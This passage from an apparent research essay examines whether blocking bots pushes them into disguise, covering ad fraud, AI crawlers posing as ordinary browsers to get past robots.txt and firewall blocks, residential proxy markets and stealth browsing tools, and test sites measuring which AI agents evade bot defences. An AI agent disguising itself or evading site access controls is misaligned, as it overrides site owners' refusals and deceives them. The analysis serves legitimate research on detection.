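Methbot and 3ve faked publishers as well as people. When ad space came up for auction, the seller could say it was on a newspaper's site, and buyers had no easy way to check. The trade group IAB Tech Lab created a standard called ads.txt to fix this. A publisher posts a file on its site listing every company allowed to sell its ad space. A buyer looks up the file and refuses any seller who isn't on it. By November 2018, more than 500,000 domains had published an ads.txt file.

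Google and White Ops checked 3ve's requests from early 2018 against these files and found that in 80.3% of the requests, the seller was not on the publisher's list. They conclude that if every company had enforced the lists, the industry would have blocked over 80% of what 3ve offered for sale. That forecast is probably too optimistic, because 3ve's operators made those offers while many buyers were not checking. Full enforcement would have given them a strong reason to work through listed sellers, as they already did for the other 20%.

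Researchers could use the introduction of ads.txt as a good natural experiment by comparing fraud at buyers who enforced its lists of authorized sellers with fraud at buyers who didn't, or by tracking fraud as enforcement spread. The 3ve figures show that publishing the lists was not enough to stop 3ve from trying to sell counterfeit ad space, but they are a single snapshot, so we can't tell from them whether fraud fell or moved elsewhere.

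Fraud could move to schemes that ads.txt doesn't prevent, such as sending bots to genuine websites. 3ve also did this, probably in part to sell the visits. The seller in such a scheme may well be listed in ads.txt, which identifies sellers but not visitors (signatures for AI agents apply a similar idea to visitors). Fraudsters can also build their own apps instead of impersonating a newspaper. The ad verification firm DoubleVerify (2025) describes a network of fake white-noise apps, exposed in 2024, each of which took at least $225,000 a month from advertisers. The operators changed their methods overnight after the exposure. In March 2025 another verification firm, Integral Ad Science, reported that its discovery of a scheme called Vapor had led to the removal of more than a hundred malicious apps from Google's app store. Neither firm links these schemes to ads.txt, so they may have arisen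 without it.

### Bots that simple filters miss

The advertising industry calls views that should not count "invalid traffic" and divides them into two kinds. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines general invalid traffic as traffic that routine checks can catch, such as bots on a published list or visits from known data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic requires advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence or substantial human work to identify. It includes bots that pose as legitimate users.

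These categories measure how hard a bot is to detect, not whether its operator means harm. Some hidden bots are harmless, although Integral Ad Science describes sophisticated bots as "malicious and designed to go undetected". For example, URLScan, which inspects suspicious web pages, uses a bot that usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that announcing the scanner "would defeat the purpose of the tool", presumably because a malicious page could show harmless content to a known scanner.

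Bots that survive a simple filter have not necessarily adapted to it. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 bots, 900 are plain and 100 are disguised. A filter that removes 99% of the plain bots and 10% of the disguised ones leaves 9 plain and 90 disguised. The disguised share rises from 10% to 91%, although no operator has changed a bot. To show adaptation, researchers have to observe operators changing their bots after the bots are blocked, as Google and White Ops did with 3ve.

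Simple filters sometimes miss even plain bots. In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which examined ads served to three bots that had nothing to do with fraud. One belongs to HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built. This bot runs from Google's data centres under a name that has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. The others were URLScan and a crawler whose owner asked to stay anonymous. Over at least five years, these bots were served ads for thousands of brands, including the US Navy. A tool that Integral Ad Science provides to publishers labelled as human 17% of page views by bots that declared themselves and 77% of page views by bots that didn't.

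Both figures are relevant to the assumption that a declared bot earns nothing. If payment depended only on those labels, a_h would be 0.17 and a_d would be 0.77. At 1.3 cents a view, hiding would then be worth 0.78 cents, or 60% of the price. But payment may not have depended on the labels at all, and the two groups of bots also differed in other ways, including the addresses they used, so the declaration doesn't explain the whole gap.

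The checking firms mainly argued that serving an ad is different from charging for it. DoubleVerify said that it removes general invalid traffic from the bill after the ad has run, and that it had correctly detected every view in Adalytics's 115 examples for which it still held full data. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of the examples. It also objected that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, though Adalytics had called its study the largest analysis of *declared* bot traffic in advertising. Integral Ad Science replied that it had flagged HTTP Archive's visits as general invalid traffic and that outsiders couldn't determine its final classifications from the labels. The Media Rating Council confirmed that its standard requires filtering after an ad is served.

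This answers much of the charge about money, but Adalytics also wrote that some advertisers' invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. It did not publish those records. In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, industry sources suggested that checking firms missed bots because selling platforms don't always pass on a visitor's user-agent string, or because the firms examine only a sample of views. One specialist thought neither sampling nor deliberate testing could account for years of inconsistent results and called it a "detection failure". Some publishers turned declared bots away themselves. The Arena Group, which owns or runs several magazine sites, used the industry's list of known bots and a bot-detection company, DataDome, and said it withheld ads from roughly 40% of its traffic.

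DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). At this stage the court has to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations are true, so it hasn't decided whether advertisers paid for bots. The judge did note that DoubleVerify itself claims to filter out only 99% of general invalid traffic before ads are served.

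### What detection added to the fraud

Advertising fraud is the clearest case so far of detection favouring deceptive software. Operators lose income when their bots are recognised, they try several disguises at once, and at least one large group changed its disguise when companies blocked it. But these operators had a motive to deceive even without detection. Zhukov was selling the claim that a person had seen an ad on a real publisher's page, which was false whether or not anyone checked. Without detectors he could have used a crude script that loaded the same page over and over, but because buyers were checking, he needed the simulated mouse and the forged addresses.

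Two harmless bots in the Adalytics study can be roughly compared with fraudsters' bots. HTTP Archive's crawler meets many of the same filters, but its owners earn nothing from the ads, and they identify it as a bot. URLScan's owners also earn nothing from the ads, but they hide their scanner because they need to see what an ordinary visitor would see. Two examples prove little, but they fit the view that filters lead operators to conceal their bots only when the operators gain something by getting past them.

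The selection also happened outside the software. People deliberately wrote each false signal into Methbot and 3ve and replaced the disguises that failed. Neither program had a task it could have done honestly, so neither is evidence of whether a system built for honest work would start to deceive under the same pressure.

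## Web scraping and crawlers that hide their names

Methbot could never have earned money if it had identified itself as a bot. Web crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, can identify themselves and still do their work, and for most of the web's history the biggest ones did. They are therefore a better test of whether denying access to honest bots leads operators to hide their bots' identities.

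### The bargain behind robots.txt

Site owners have used robots.txt since 1994, and it became a de facto standard. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "polite request" that a crawler can ignore, or avoid by changing its name.

Search engines had good reason to identify themselves and obey site owners' rules. They needed pages to list, and site owners wanted the readers that search engines sent. That is still true of Google. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* looked at 70 large publishers in 2026 and found that 66 restricted at least one AI crawler, while all 70 allowed Google's crawler, Googlebot, some access. In the earlier inequality, a_h for Googlebot is close to 1, so Google would gain almost nothing by disguising it.

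AI companies collect text to train their models, and their chatbots fetch pages to answer questions. In both cases, the person who reads the chatbot's answer may never visit the site. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI crawled 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may be too high, because visits that start in a phone app often don't show where they came from, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

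Site owners quickly began naming AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 578,000 sites named OpenAI's GPTBot by November 2023, a few months after sites began listing it. The number naming Anthropic's ClaudeBot rose from 2,382 to 30,000 in four months. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that eight in ten of the biggest news sites now block AI training bots. A manager at the Telegraph explained that there was "almost no value exchange". But owners can only name the crawlers they know about, so these rules applied first to companies that had published their crawlers' names.

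### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service that answers questions from web pages, of hiding the identity of some of its crawlers. Perplexity had published the names of two crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Some of Cloudflare's customers had barred both in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules, but complained that Perplexity could still access their pages.

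Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on several new domains that the company bought and that no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers at the firewall, but Perplexity still answered questions about the sites with details of their content. Cloudflare reported that after it blocked the declared crawler, another visitor arrived that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and switched between network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under Perplexity's own name and attributed to Perplexity another 3 to 6 million under the Chrome identity. If that is right, Perplexity hid between a tenth and a quarter of its traffic.

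Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the rule and showed a block page instead, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other visitor followed it. By Cloudflare's account, only one of the two companies disguised its crawler after being refused access.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had misunderstood its product. It argued that a crawler visits millions of pages in case somebody wants them later, while Perplexity's assistant fetches a page only when a person asks a question, and does not store the page or train on it. It pointed out that Google also has fetchers that put a user's request ahead of robots.txt. It also said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for many customers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than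 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

The point about users is a fair reason to ignore robots.txt if an assistant is just a more convenient browser, but it does not explain why the assistant would identify itself as Chrome after a site had refused Perplexity-User. The point about BrowserBase could be correct without invalidating Cloudflare's test. The test domains were new and unlisted, so somebody almost certainly visited them on Perplexity's behalf. If that visit went through BrowserBase, the hidden traffic would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower estimate, but Perplexity would still have got past the block under another name.

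Cloudflare sells bot blocking, and it had launched a campaign for publishers' control over AI crawlers a month earlier. It didn't publish the details of how it recognised the hidden crawler. It also didn't describe a comparison test on new domains that had no block, so its test can't rule out that Perplexity sent some requests under Chrome's name to all sites, whether or not they blocked it. The disguise does seem to have helped Perplexity, though. When Cloudflare stopped the hidden crawler too, Perplexity drew on other websites and gave vaguer answers.

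After Perplexity was caught, Cloudflare took the company off its list of verified bots and added the hidden crawler to the rules that Cloudflare's customers use to block AI bots.

### Tracing chatbots with planted text

Cloudflare can compare traffic across millions of sites, but the owner of a single site usually can't tell which company sent a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome. Seiden and colleagues solved this problem by giving each visitor a different text.

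The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks in the text. Whenever a new combination of user-agent string and network appeared, the server filled the blanks with new details and showed that visitor the same details on every later visit. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The sites stayed open for two months. In March and April 2026, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, it had probably got its text from the second visitor.

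A chatbot might also guess a city correctly, so the researchers ignored matches on a single detail. Each detail came from a list of at least a thousand possibilities, so the chance of guessing two was roughly one in a million. They also excluded all numbers, since a chatbot might mention the year 2024 for many reasons.

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots repeated enough planted text for the researchers to trace it to particular visitors. Six had used text from visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers: Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Upstage's Solar and Reka. Solar's text came only from such visitors. Kimi's came from visitors that used eight different browser and app names, and the researchers infer that Kimi works through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

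Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated text that the server had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Where the crawler and the chatbot belonged to different companies, the researchers checked that the crawler came from the search engine's own network, so these chatbots had probably used search results instead of visiting the sites themselves. Some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of text collected by Googlebot was not. Site owners who want to keep their text out of such a chatbot may also have to leave the search engine, which few can do without.

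A crawler that sends a browser's name is only weak evidence of an intent to hide, because a developer who fetches pages with an ordinary browser sends that browser's name by default. This could explain Reka's single Chrome name, but it probably doesn't explain Kimi's eight names.

The study offers little evidence that blocking causes crawlers to disguise themselves. During the first two months the sites had no robots.txt file, and ERNIE, Grok, Solar and Reka already visited under browser names. The researchers then barred all bots from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. Four new names appeared on the barred sites. One was Baiduspider for ERNIE, which is not a disguise because it is the declared crawler of ERNIE's owner, Baidu. The other three were browser names: Chrome for Qwen, Safari for Grok and Edge for Solar. Qwen's Chrome and Grok's Safari also appeared on the other ten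 sites once those came back online, though those sites had never barred any bots. Solar's Edge appeared only on the barred sites, but Solar had used other browsers' names from the start. The companies had probably changed something in the meantime, or the first round of questions had missed these visitors.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating text from both groups of sites, mostly, it seems, because they or a search engine had stored it earlier. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both groups. No site in the experiment barred bots from its first day, so the results don't show which crawlers obey a ban. The experiment also included no firewall blocks, which may be why Perplexity's text came only from PerplexityBot and Googlebot, with no sign of the crawler posing as Chrome. Or Perplexity may have changed its methods after the accusation, as Cloudflare had predicted it would.

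### How often crawlers obey

Most figures on whether bots obey robots.txt come from TollBit, which sells licences and paywalls for bots and so benefits when publishers worry about them. TollBit (2025) reported that the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. The trade magazine Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the last quarter of 2025 and that ChatGPT violated robots.txt most often.

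This rise could have come from publishers closing more pages to bots, even if bots were no more likely to ignore robots.txt. Imagine a bot that makes 1,000 requests a day and never reads robots.txt. If sites disallow 3% of the pages it requests, TollBit will count about 30 violations a day. If they disallow 30%, it will count about 300. Publishers did close many more pages in this period. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen by 336% in a year.

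TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. According to a summary by Fernandez (2026), *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, about 15% of the page-fetching AI agents that TollBit identified reached forbidden pages on European sites with such rules. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 30% because it is a share of agents, while the earlier figures are shares of requests. The results also varied widely between agents. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them, while some agents stayed below 15%.

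In Cloudflare's August 2025 test, ChatGPT-User stopped at both refusals. OpenAI may have changed the crawler's behaviour since then, or a test on a few domains may have missed behaviour that occurs across thousands. TollBit also counts every request to a closed page as a violation, even when the operator's documentation says the rules don't apply to that request.

ChatGPT-User reached those pages under its own name. An agent that identifies itself but ignores robots.txt is disobeying the site, not deceiving it, and the site can still block it at the firewall. TollBit's figures provide little evidence about disguise because they leave out crawlers that pass as human readers.

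Firewalls have begun to refuse more AI bots. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, found that servers answered 13% of AI bots' requests with "forbidden" in November 2026, up from 5.9% in January but down from 17.3% in October. The share of robots.txt files in its sample that barred GPTBot rose from 12.8% to 21.5% in eight weeks. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* describes nearly four in ten of the world's top sites as closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells scraping tools, and this figure might encourage customers to buy them.

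### Publishers that refuse strangers

Some publishers now bar all bots except those on an approved list, instead of barring only the ones they have listed as unwanted. The Atlantic made this change at the end of 2025, and the magazine company People Inc. did so at the start of 2026. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported in June that both companies had switched in May. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, also switched in May, but this wasn't public until Deck (2026), *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reported it in November. The practice is still rare. Known Agents, a company that sells publishers tools for controlling bots, checked the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2% barred all bots by default.

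The Journal's list of allowed bots has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three of OpenAI's crawlers. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, the Journal's parent company. Time allows about 70 bots. Reuters allows a bot if it brings in licensing money, readers or advertising revenue, or if the site needs the bot to run.

Reuters and Dow Jones put these lists in robots.txt, which a scraper can ignore. People Inc. went further and refuses unlisted bots at the server, which raised the number of names it blocks from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how the local news site Local News Matters also moved to hard blocking, but only after bots had ignored its robots.txt file.

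At least one publisher blocks scrapers expecting that this will lead some of them to disguise themselves. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. told an industry event that "friction is really the goal". She welcomed the two seconds that a block adds for most scrapers, even those that get through, and said that a scraper that has to pay for a residential proxy loses part of its profit. In the terms of the inequality, she wants to raise c, the cost of disguise.

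A list of welcome bots gives companies different incentives. OpenAI benefits from its place on the Journal's list only if its crawlers use their real names, so it has a reason to be open. A start-up that names its crawler honestly but has no contract is shut out from the start. It can negotiate, go without the pages, or hide its crawler's identity. Reuters hopes it will negotiate, and says that this has worked before. But negotiating with hundreds of publishers is slow and expensive for a small company, which can give its crawler a browser's name for free.

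### The suits against scraping firms

A blocked company can also buy the text from somebody else. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi two months later. Both suits relied on section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works.

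Google has lost twice so far. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Google had not plausibly shown that the people who own the copyright in its search results had authorized its anti-scraping system, as Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports. On 9 November she dismissed the amended complaint, and said the case would end for good unless Google tried again by 30 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not rule that the scraping was lawful.

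Reddit has done better in court than Google. It alleges that SerpApi took Reddit posts from Google's search results and that Perplexity obtained them that way. Eleven days after Google's first defeat, a judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The case was still under way in November. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, criticizes both suits. He points out that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi scraped Google and not Reddit, and that Google built its own business by scraping the web.

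Neither court has made a scraping firm pay for posing as a person, so for now the loss from being caught, L, is mostly lawyers' fees. Amazon's suit against Perplexity deals more directly with an agent that did not identify itself. Google may be making more progress by technical means, since Schwartz notes that it has been stopping many scrapers without the court's help.

### Which came first

If blocking causes disguise, the block should come before the disguise. In Cloudflare's test, a crawler gave a site a false name after that site had refused it. This is the best evidence in this field, but it concerns only one company, which disputes the account, and Cloudflare sells blocking services. The order of events at SerpApi is less clear, but the company would have little reason to pose as ordinary users if Google accepted automated searches.

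The canary sites are evidence against blocking as the cause, because several chatbots' visitors used browser names there before anyone had barred them. But a company sets up its crawler once for the whole web, and by 2026 a large part of the web refused AI crawlers, so its developers may have chosen a browser's name because of refusals elsewhere. They may also have picked a convenient tool and left its settings alone. Nobody outside these companies knows which. Researchers such as Seiden and colleagues, who already have most of the equipment, could test this by opening a few hundred similar sites and blocking declared AI crawlers at the firewall on a random half of them from the first day. They could then compare how often each chatbot repeats text shown only to visitors with browser names.

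Large crawlers that declare their names are the strongest evidence that blocking doesn't always lead to disguise. Hundreds of thousands of sites have named GPTBot in their robots.txt files since 2023, and OpenAI still runs it under that name. ChatGPT-User also identifies itself, though PPC Land reports that more sites bar it than any other bot of its type.

Crawlers that keep their names may do so partly because they lose less than the number of bans suggests. Servers refused 13% of AI bots' requests in November 2026. Even a perfect disguise could have recovered only those pages, so for an average bot it would have been worthwhile only if its cost and risk per request came to less than 13% of a page's value. This doesn't count the pages that a crawler never requests because it obeys robots.txt. But a company that wants those pages can ignore robots.txt and keep its name, which costs less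 than a disguise and risks no fraud claim. Judging by TollBit's figures, ChatGPT-User often does this.

OpenAI also has licences and places on publishers' lists to protect, and being caught disguising a crawler even once could put all of them at risk. That reasoning doesn't fit every company. xAI, Alibaba and Baidu are also large and well known, yet text collected by visitors that identified themselves as browsers still reached their chatbots. They may have fewer contracts with Western publishers to lose, but this is a guess.

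A company can also identify its own crawler truthfully while getting data from a supplier that disguises its scrapers. Reddit alleges that Perplexity got Reddit posts from SerpApi, which disguised its automated Google searches as those of ordinary users. If a block on PerplexityBot leads Perplexity to buy from such a supplier, PerplexityBot will still use its true name in every request, and a survey of crawlers will count it as openly identified. The site that set the block will receive no requests from either company, because the supplier takes the text from Google.

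## The market for disguise, and whether disguise works

The supplier in Reddit's complaint disguised its own scrapers and sold the text they collected. Other companies sell only the disguise, so a developer can hide a bot without knowing how to do it. Some rent out household internet connections, and others alter browsers to remove the signs that a program is controlling them. Newer companies run browsers in the cloud for AI agents, and several advertise stealth as a feature.

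### Household connections for rent

When a site blocks a household address that a residential proxy service is using, it may also shut out the people who live there, and the next request can come from a different home. Riley Kilmer of Spur, a firm that tracks proxy networks, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that AI scraping through such addresses is "really difficult to block, because there's a risk of blocking real people". 3ve's operators had the same protection when they impersonated active networks, because blocking those networks risked blocking their real users.

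*Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of residential proxy services. In 2017 the researchers spent $2,800 on five services and sent 62 million requests through them to their own web servers. Each request carried a unique label, so the researchers could see which address had delivered it. They counted 6.18 million addresses and judged 95% of them residential. Only 2.2% of the addresses appeared on public blacklists, so a site that relied on those lists would have missed nearly all of them.

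Mi and colleagues concluded that none of the five services relied entirely on consent, although the sellers said that householders had joined willingly. The researchers found about 237,000 household devices that hackers had probably taken over. One of the services, IAPS Security, was reselling connections from Luminati, now called Bright Data. Unlike Luminati, IAPS did not check its customers' backgrounds, and it took payment in bitcoin.

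Sellers still get access to home internet connections in much the same ways. Many pay app developers to include proxy code in unrelated apps. The operators of IPIDEA, a network based in China, usually paid developers per download, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. It also quotes Google's finding that sellers' claims of ethical sourcing are "often incorrect or overstated". Some free VPN services mention bandwidth sharing in their terms, which few people read. Other devices are already infected when sold. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that researchers had linked Popa, a network of millions of hijacked TV boxes, to NetNut, a proxy seller run by a publicly traded Israeli company. But sellers differ, and Spur says that Bright Data and Oxylabs hold video calls with all their customers and forbid them to resell access.

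In January 2026 Google took down the web domains of IPIDEA, then one of the largest residential proxy networks in the world (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). The network operator Lumen estimates that IPIDEA lost about a third of its traffic and a quarter of its devices. But IPIDEA was working again within hours, and by early July it was larger than before.

It recovered partly because sellers supply one another. Google (2026) observed that proxy operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors. The address-data firm IPInfo told the Australian outlet iTnews that 46% of all residential proxy addresses appeared in more than one seller's pool (*AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*). In July, Google, the FBI and Lumen also acted against NetNut. Another network, G3Proxy, had already moved most of its control servers from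 the United States to China about a month after the action against IPIDEA. Lumen thinks G3Proxy's operators wanted to avoid similar action. If so, they were adapting to law enforcement and platform bans, since websites' bot detection had not changed.

### Who pays, and how much

Some customers compare prices or research sales leads, while others commit advertising fraud or try stolen passwords. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 hacking groups using IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

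AI companies and their suppliers are a growing part of the market. Proxyway, which compares 13 proxy companies in *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026), says that AI firms have become the largest group of customers for some of them. Kilmer told KrebsOnSecurity that many scrapers working for AI projects turn to residential proxies where a site has restricted access, for example by requiring a login. If she is right, these customers pay for disguise where a site would otherwise refuse them, as the market version of the selection claim predicts. But this is one observer's account, and her firm sells information about proxies.

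The price of residential proxies has fallen a long way. One service that Mi and colleagues bought had raised its price from $3 to $25 per gigabyte within six months, but by 2025 the median was about $4, down 53% in a year, according to Proxyway figures repeated in Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* (2026). At the bottom of the market, TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* mentions a seller, Maskify, that charges 30 cents and gets its connections from hijacked devices.

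These prices can stand in for c, the cost of disguise per visit. If booking a restaurant table transfers 20 megabytes, the household address costs 50 cents at $25 per gigabyte, 8 cents at the 2025 median of $4, and 0.6 cents at Maskify's price. In the earlier worked example, an agent that declared itself lost 10 cents a visit. Disguise would therefore lose money at the highest price. Before counting the risk of being caught, it would save 2 cents a visit at the 2025 median and 9.4 cents at Maskify's price.

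Ben Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking firm Synthient, told iTnews that prices had fallen largely because of networks such as IPIDEA that rely on hijacked devices. Disguise is cheap partly because these networks use householders' bandwidth without paying or asking them. Takedowns should raise the price, but probably not for long while sellers can restock from one another.

### Disguise as a component

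A bot using a household address can still be detected through its browser. Scripts on a page can often identify an automated browser, sometimes from a setting that reports automation, so a second trade sells ways to change what the browser reports. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that promised "realistic and undetectable" visits and sent it to a test site running two detection products, DataDome and BotD. About 53% of the half a million requests got past DataDome, and about 45% got past BotD.

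The researchers then checked for traits that contradicted each other within one fingerprint or changed when they should have stayed the same. This check cut the evasion rates by 45% to 48%, but it also flagged about 3% of real users, or roughly 32,000 people on a site with a million human visitors.

Disguise for AI agents often comes as an option in a larger product. Crawl4AI, a free crawler that uses a language model, has a "stealth" mode and an "undetected browser" mode, and the code for each came from a separate free project. BrowserUse, whose software lets a language model operate a browser, advertises stealth features for its cloud service, including CAPTCHA solving and a choice of country. Skyvern, a competitor, advertises residential proxies. A developer might rent a language model from one company and a browser from another, which might in turn rent its household IP addresses from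 a reseller.

This division of labour shifts competitive pressure onto the sellers of disguise, who lose customers when a disguise fails. A developer whose agent can't get into a site can change a setting or switch suppliers, and doesn't have to redesign the agent. New sellers can also enter the market easily. Proxyway found more than 50 that started in 2025, most of which resell other companies' residential networks or build banks of SIM cards.

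But buyers have trouble judging what they get. IPIDEA advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand, while Synthient saw only about 51,000 of IPIDEA's addresses there over a week. A week's observation will miss some addresses, though probably not 95% of them. When a visit fails, the customer may also be unable to tell whether the address, the browser or the agent's behaviour caused the failure. Sellers can therefore do well with low prices and big claims, and advertised disguises may spread faster than effective ones.

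The language model may have no information about the disguise, because operators don't have to give it the address its requests come from. In a related test, Fayolle and colleagues studied bots on protected sites and gave agents an alternative prompt that allowed them to change their identifying traits and use outside tools to get past defences. The prompt did not improve the agents' overall success, and the researchers saw no sign that any agent used this permission to alter its browser's traits. The disguises in that study came from the software around the models.

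Buying disguise may even reduce the pressure on the model to deceive. If a developer trains an agent in a browser that already gets past the checks, the agent is refused less often, so training is less likely to reward it for hiding. This is an inference that none of these studies has tested. It would also apply only to checks the browser can handle, because the model itself still has to respond to a checkbox or a direct question.

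### Nine protected sites

Fayolle and colleagues built ten test sites, of which one had no defences, seven had one each and two had a combination of four. They tested twelve tools on the sites: three simple scrapers, three programs that let a script control a real browser, and six AI agents. The sites received 1,449 visits in January and February 2026, including 40 by people. To succeed, an AI agent generally had to fill in and submit a short form, although Crawl4AI, which is built for collecting pages, only had to read a code from the page.

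| Agent and setting | Protected sites passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw (Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5) | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome (Opus 4.5) | 7 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 |
| Skyvern | 6 |
| BrowserUse in the cloud, default | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| BrowserUse in the cloud, stealth | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, default | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, undetected browser | 6 |

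The two agents that passed everything don't advertise stealth, though OpenClaw's source code mentions reducing the signs of automation. Both worked in an ordinary copy of Chrome on the researchers' own machines. Some of the failures in the table were refusals. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to solve one CAPTCHA, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block.

BrowserUse did worse in stealth mode even with the same language model, Sonnet 4.5, probably because of the IP addresses it used. Its ordinary cloud service sent nearly all its visits through household addresses. In stealth mode, 98% came from data centres, through addresses that Cloudflare and Google already distrusted. The researchers couldn't tell whether BrowserUse did this deliberately or by mistake.

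Disguise often backfired in this study, but not always. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed only some of what the browser reported, which produced combinations rare among real visitors. Its undetected mode, which makes deeper changes, passed one more site than the default mode did, but it failed reCAPTCHA v3, which the default had passed.

Agents that got past a defence could still be distinguished from people. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on the visits, excluding those by simple scrapers, and it correctly identified the visitor as a human or a specific tool 99.3% of the time. It was right 60% of the time using only network addresses and 93% using only browser traits. A site's operator could have recognised OpenClaw from such evidence, but all nine defences let it in. Selection depends on which agents sites actually turn away, and the defences that sites commonly use detect much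 less than researchers can.

*FP-Agent*, the study of seven agents and 56 students, reports similar results but finds browser traits less useful. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.82 for browser traits and above 0.99 for typing, scrolling and mouse movements. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But behaviour depends on the task, and when they trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits added, it stayed above 0.93.

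Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents "do not actively evade detection out of the box", though Skyvern did change some of its browser's traits. It reported the same screen size and time zone on a Mac as on a Linux machine, which set it apart from the other agents on the Mac. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, which Meta owns, and the researchers think the tools recognised it because it identifies itself.

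The honeysite study has limits that could bias its results in either direction. Its local tools connected from university addresses, which have a good reputation, so they might do worse from elsewhere. The researchers also left the agents and the CAPTCHAs mostly on their default settings, while a determined operator would adjust the disguise and a worried site owner would tighten the defence. All the human visits came from the same two Linux laptops, so the classifier's data included very little of the variety in real people's browsers. *FP-Agent* has more varied human data, but all of it comes from undergraduates at one university.

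Cloudflare's defences may also be better than these tests suggest. A spokesperson told iTnews that the company can identify bots whatever address they use, by looking at millions of characteristics. Its free bot blocker didn't do so in the honeysite test, but neither study tested Cloudflare's paid service.

### When sellers learn

A disguise that gets an agent refused more often isn't worth using, even if it is free. In the earlier inequality, a_d is then smaller than a_h, so the left side is negative. The honeysite results don't quite show this, because they compare disguised agents with agents that mostly didn't declare themselves, whereas a_h refers to agents that do. But they suggest that a customer of BrowserUse's cloud service would have done better with stealth turned off. If customers noticed, selection would work against that disguise, but some might not notice, for the same reasons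 that these products are hard to judge.

Sellers can learn from failure. BrowserUse might only have to route its stealth traffic differently. Both research teams published their code and data, which sellers can use to test their products as easily as site owners can. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months, but don't attribute the changes to detection. Wang and colleagues expect agents to get better at imitating people, and warn that the traits they measured may become less useful.

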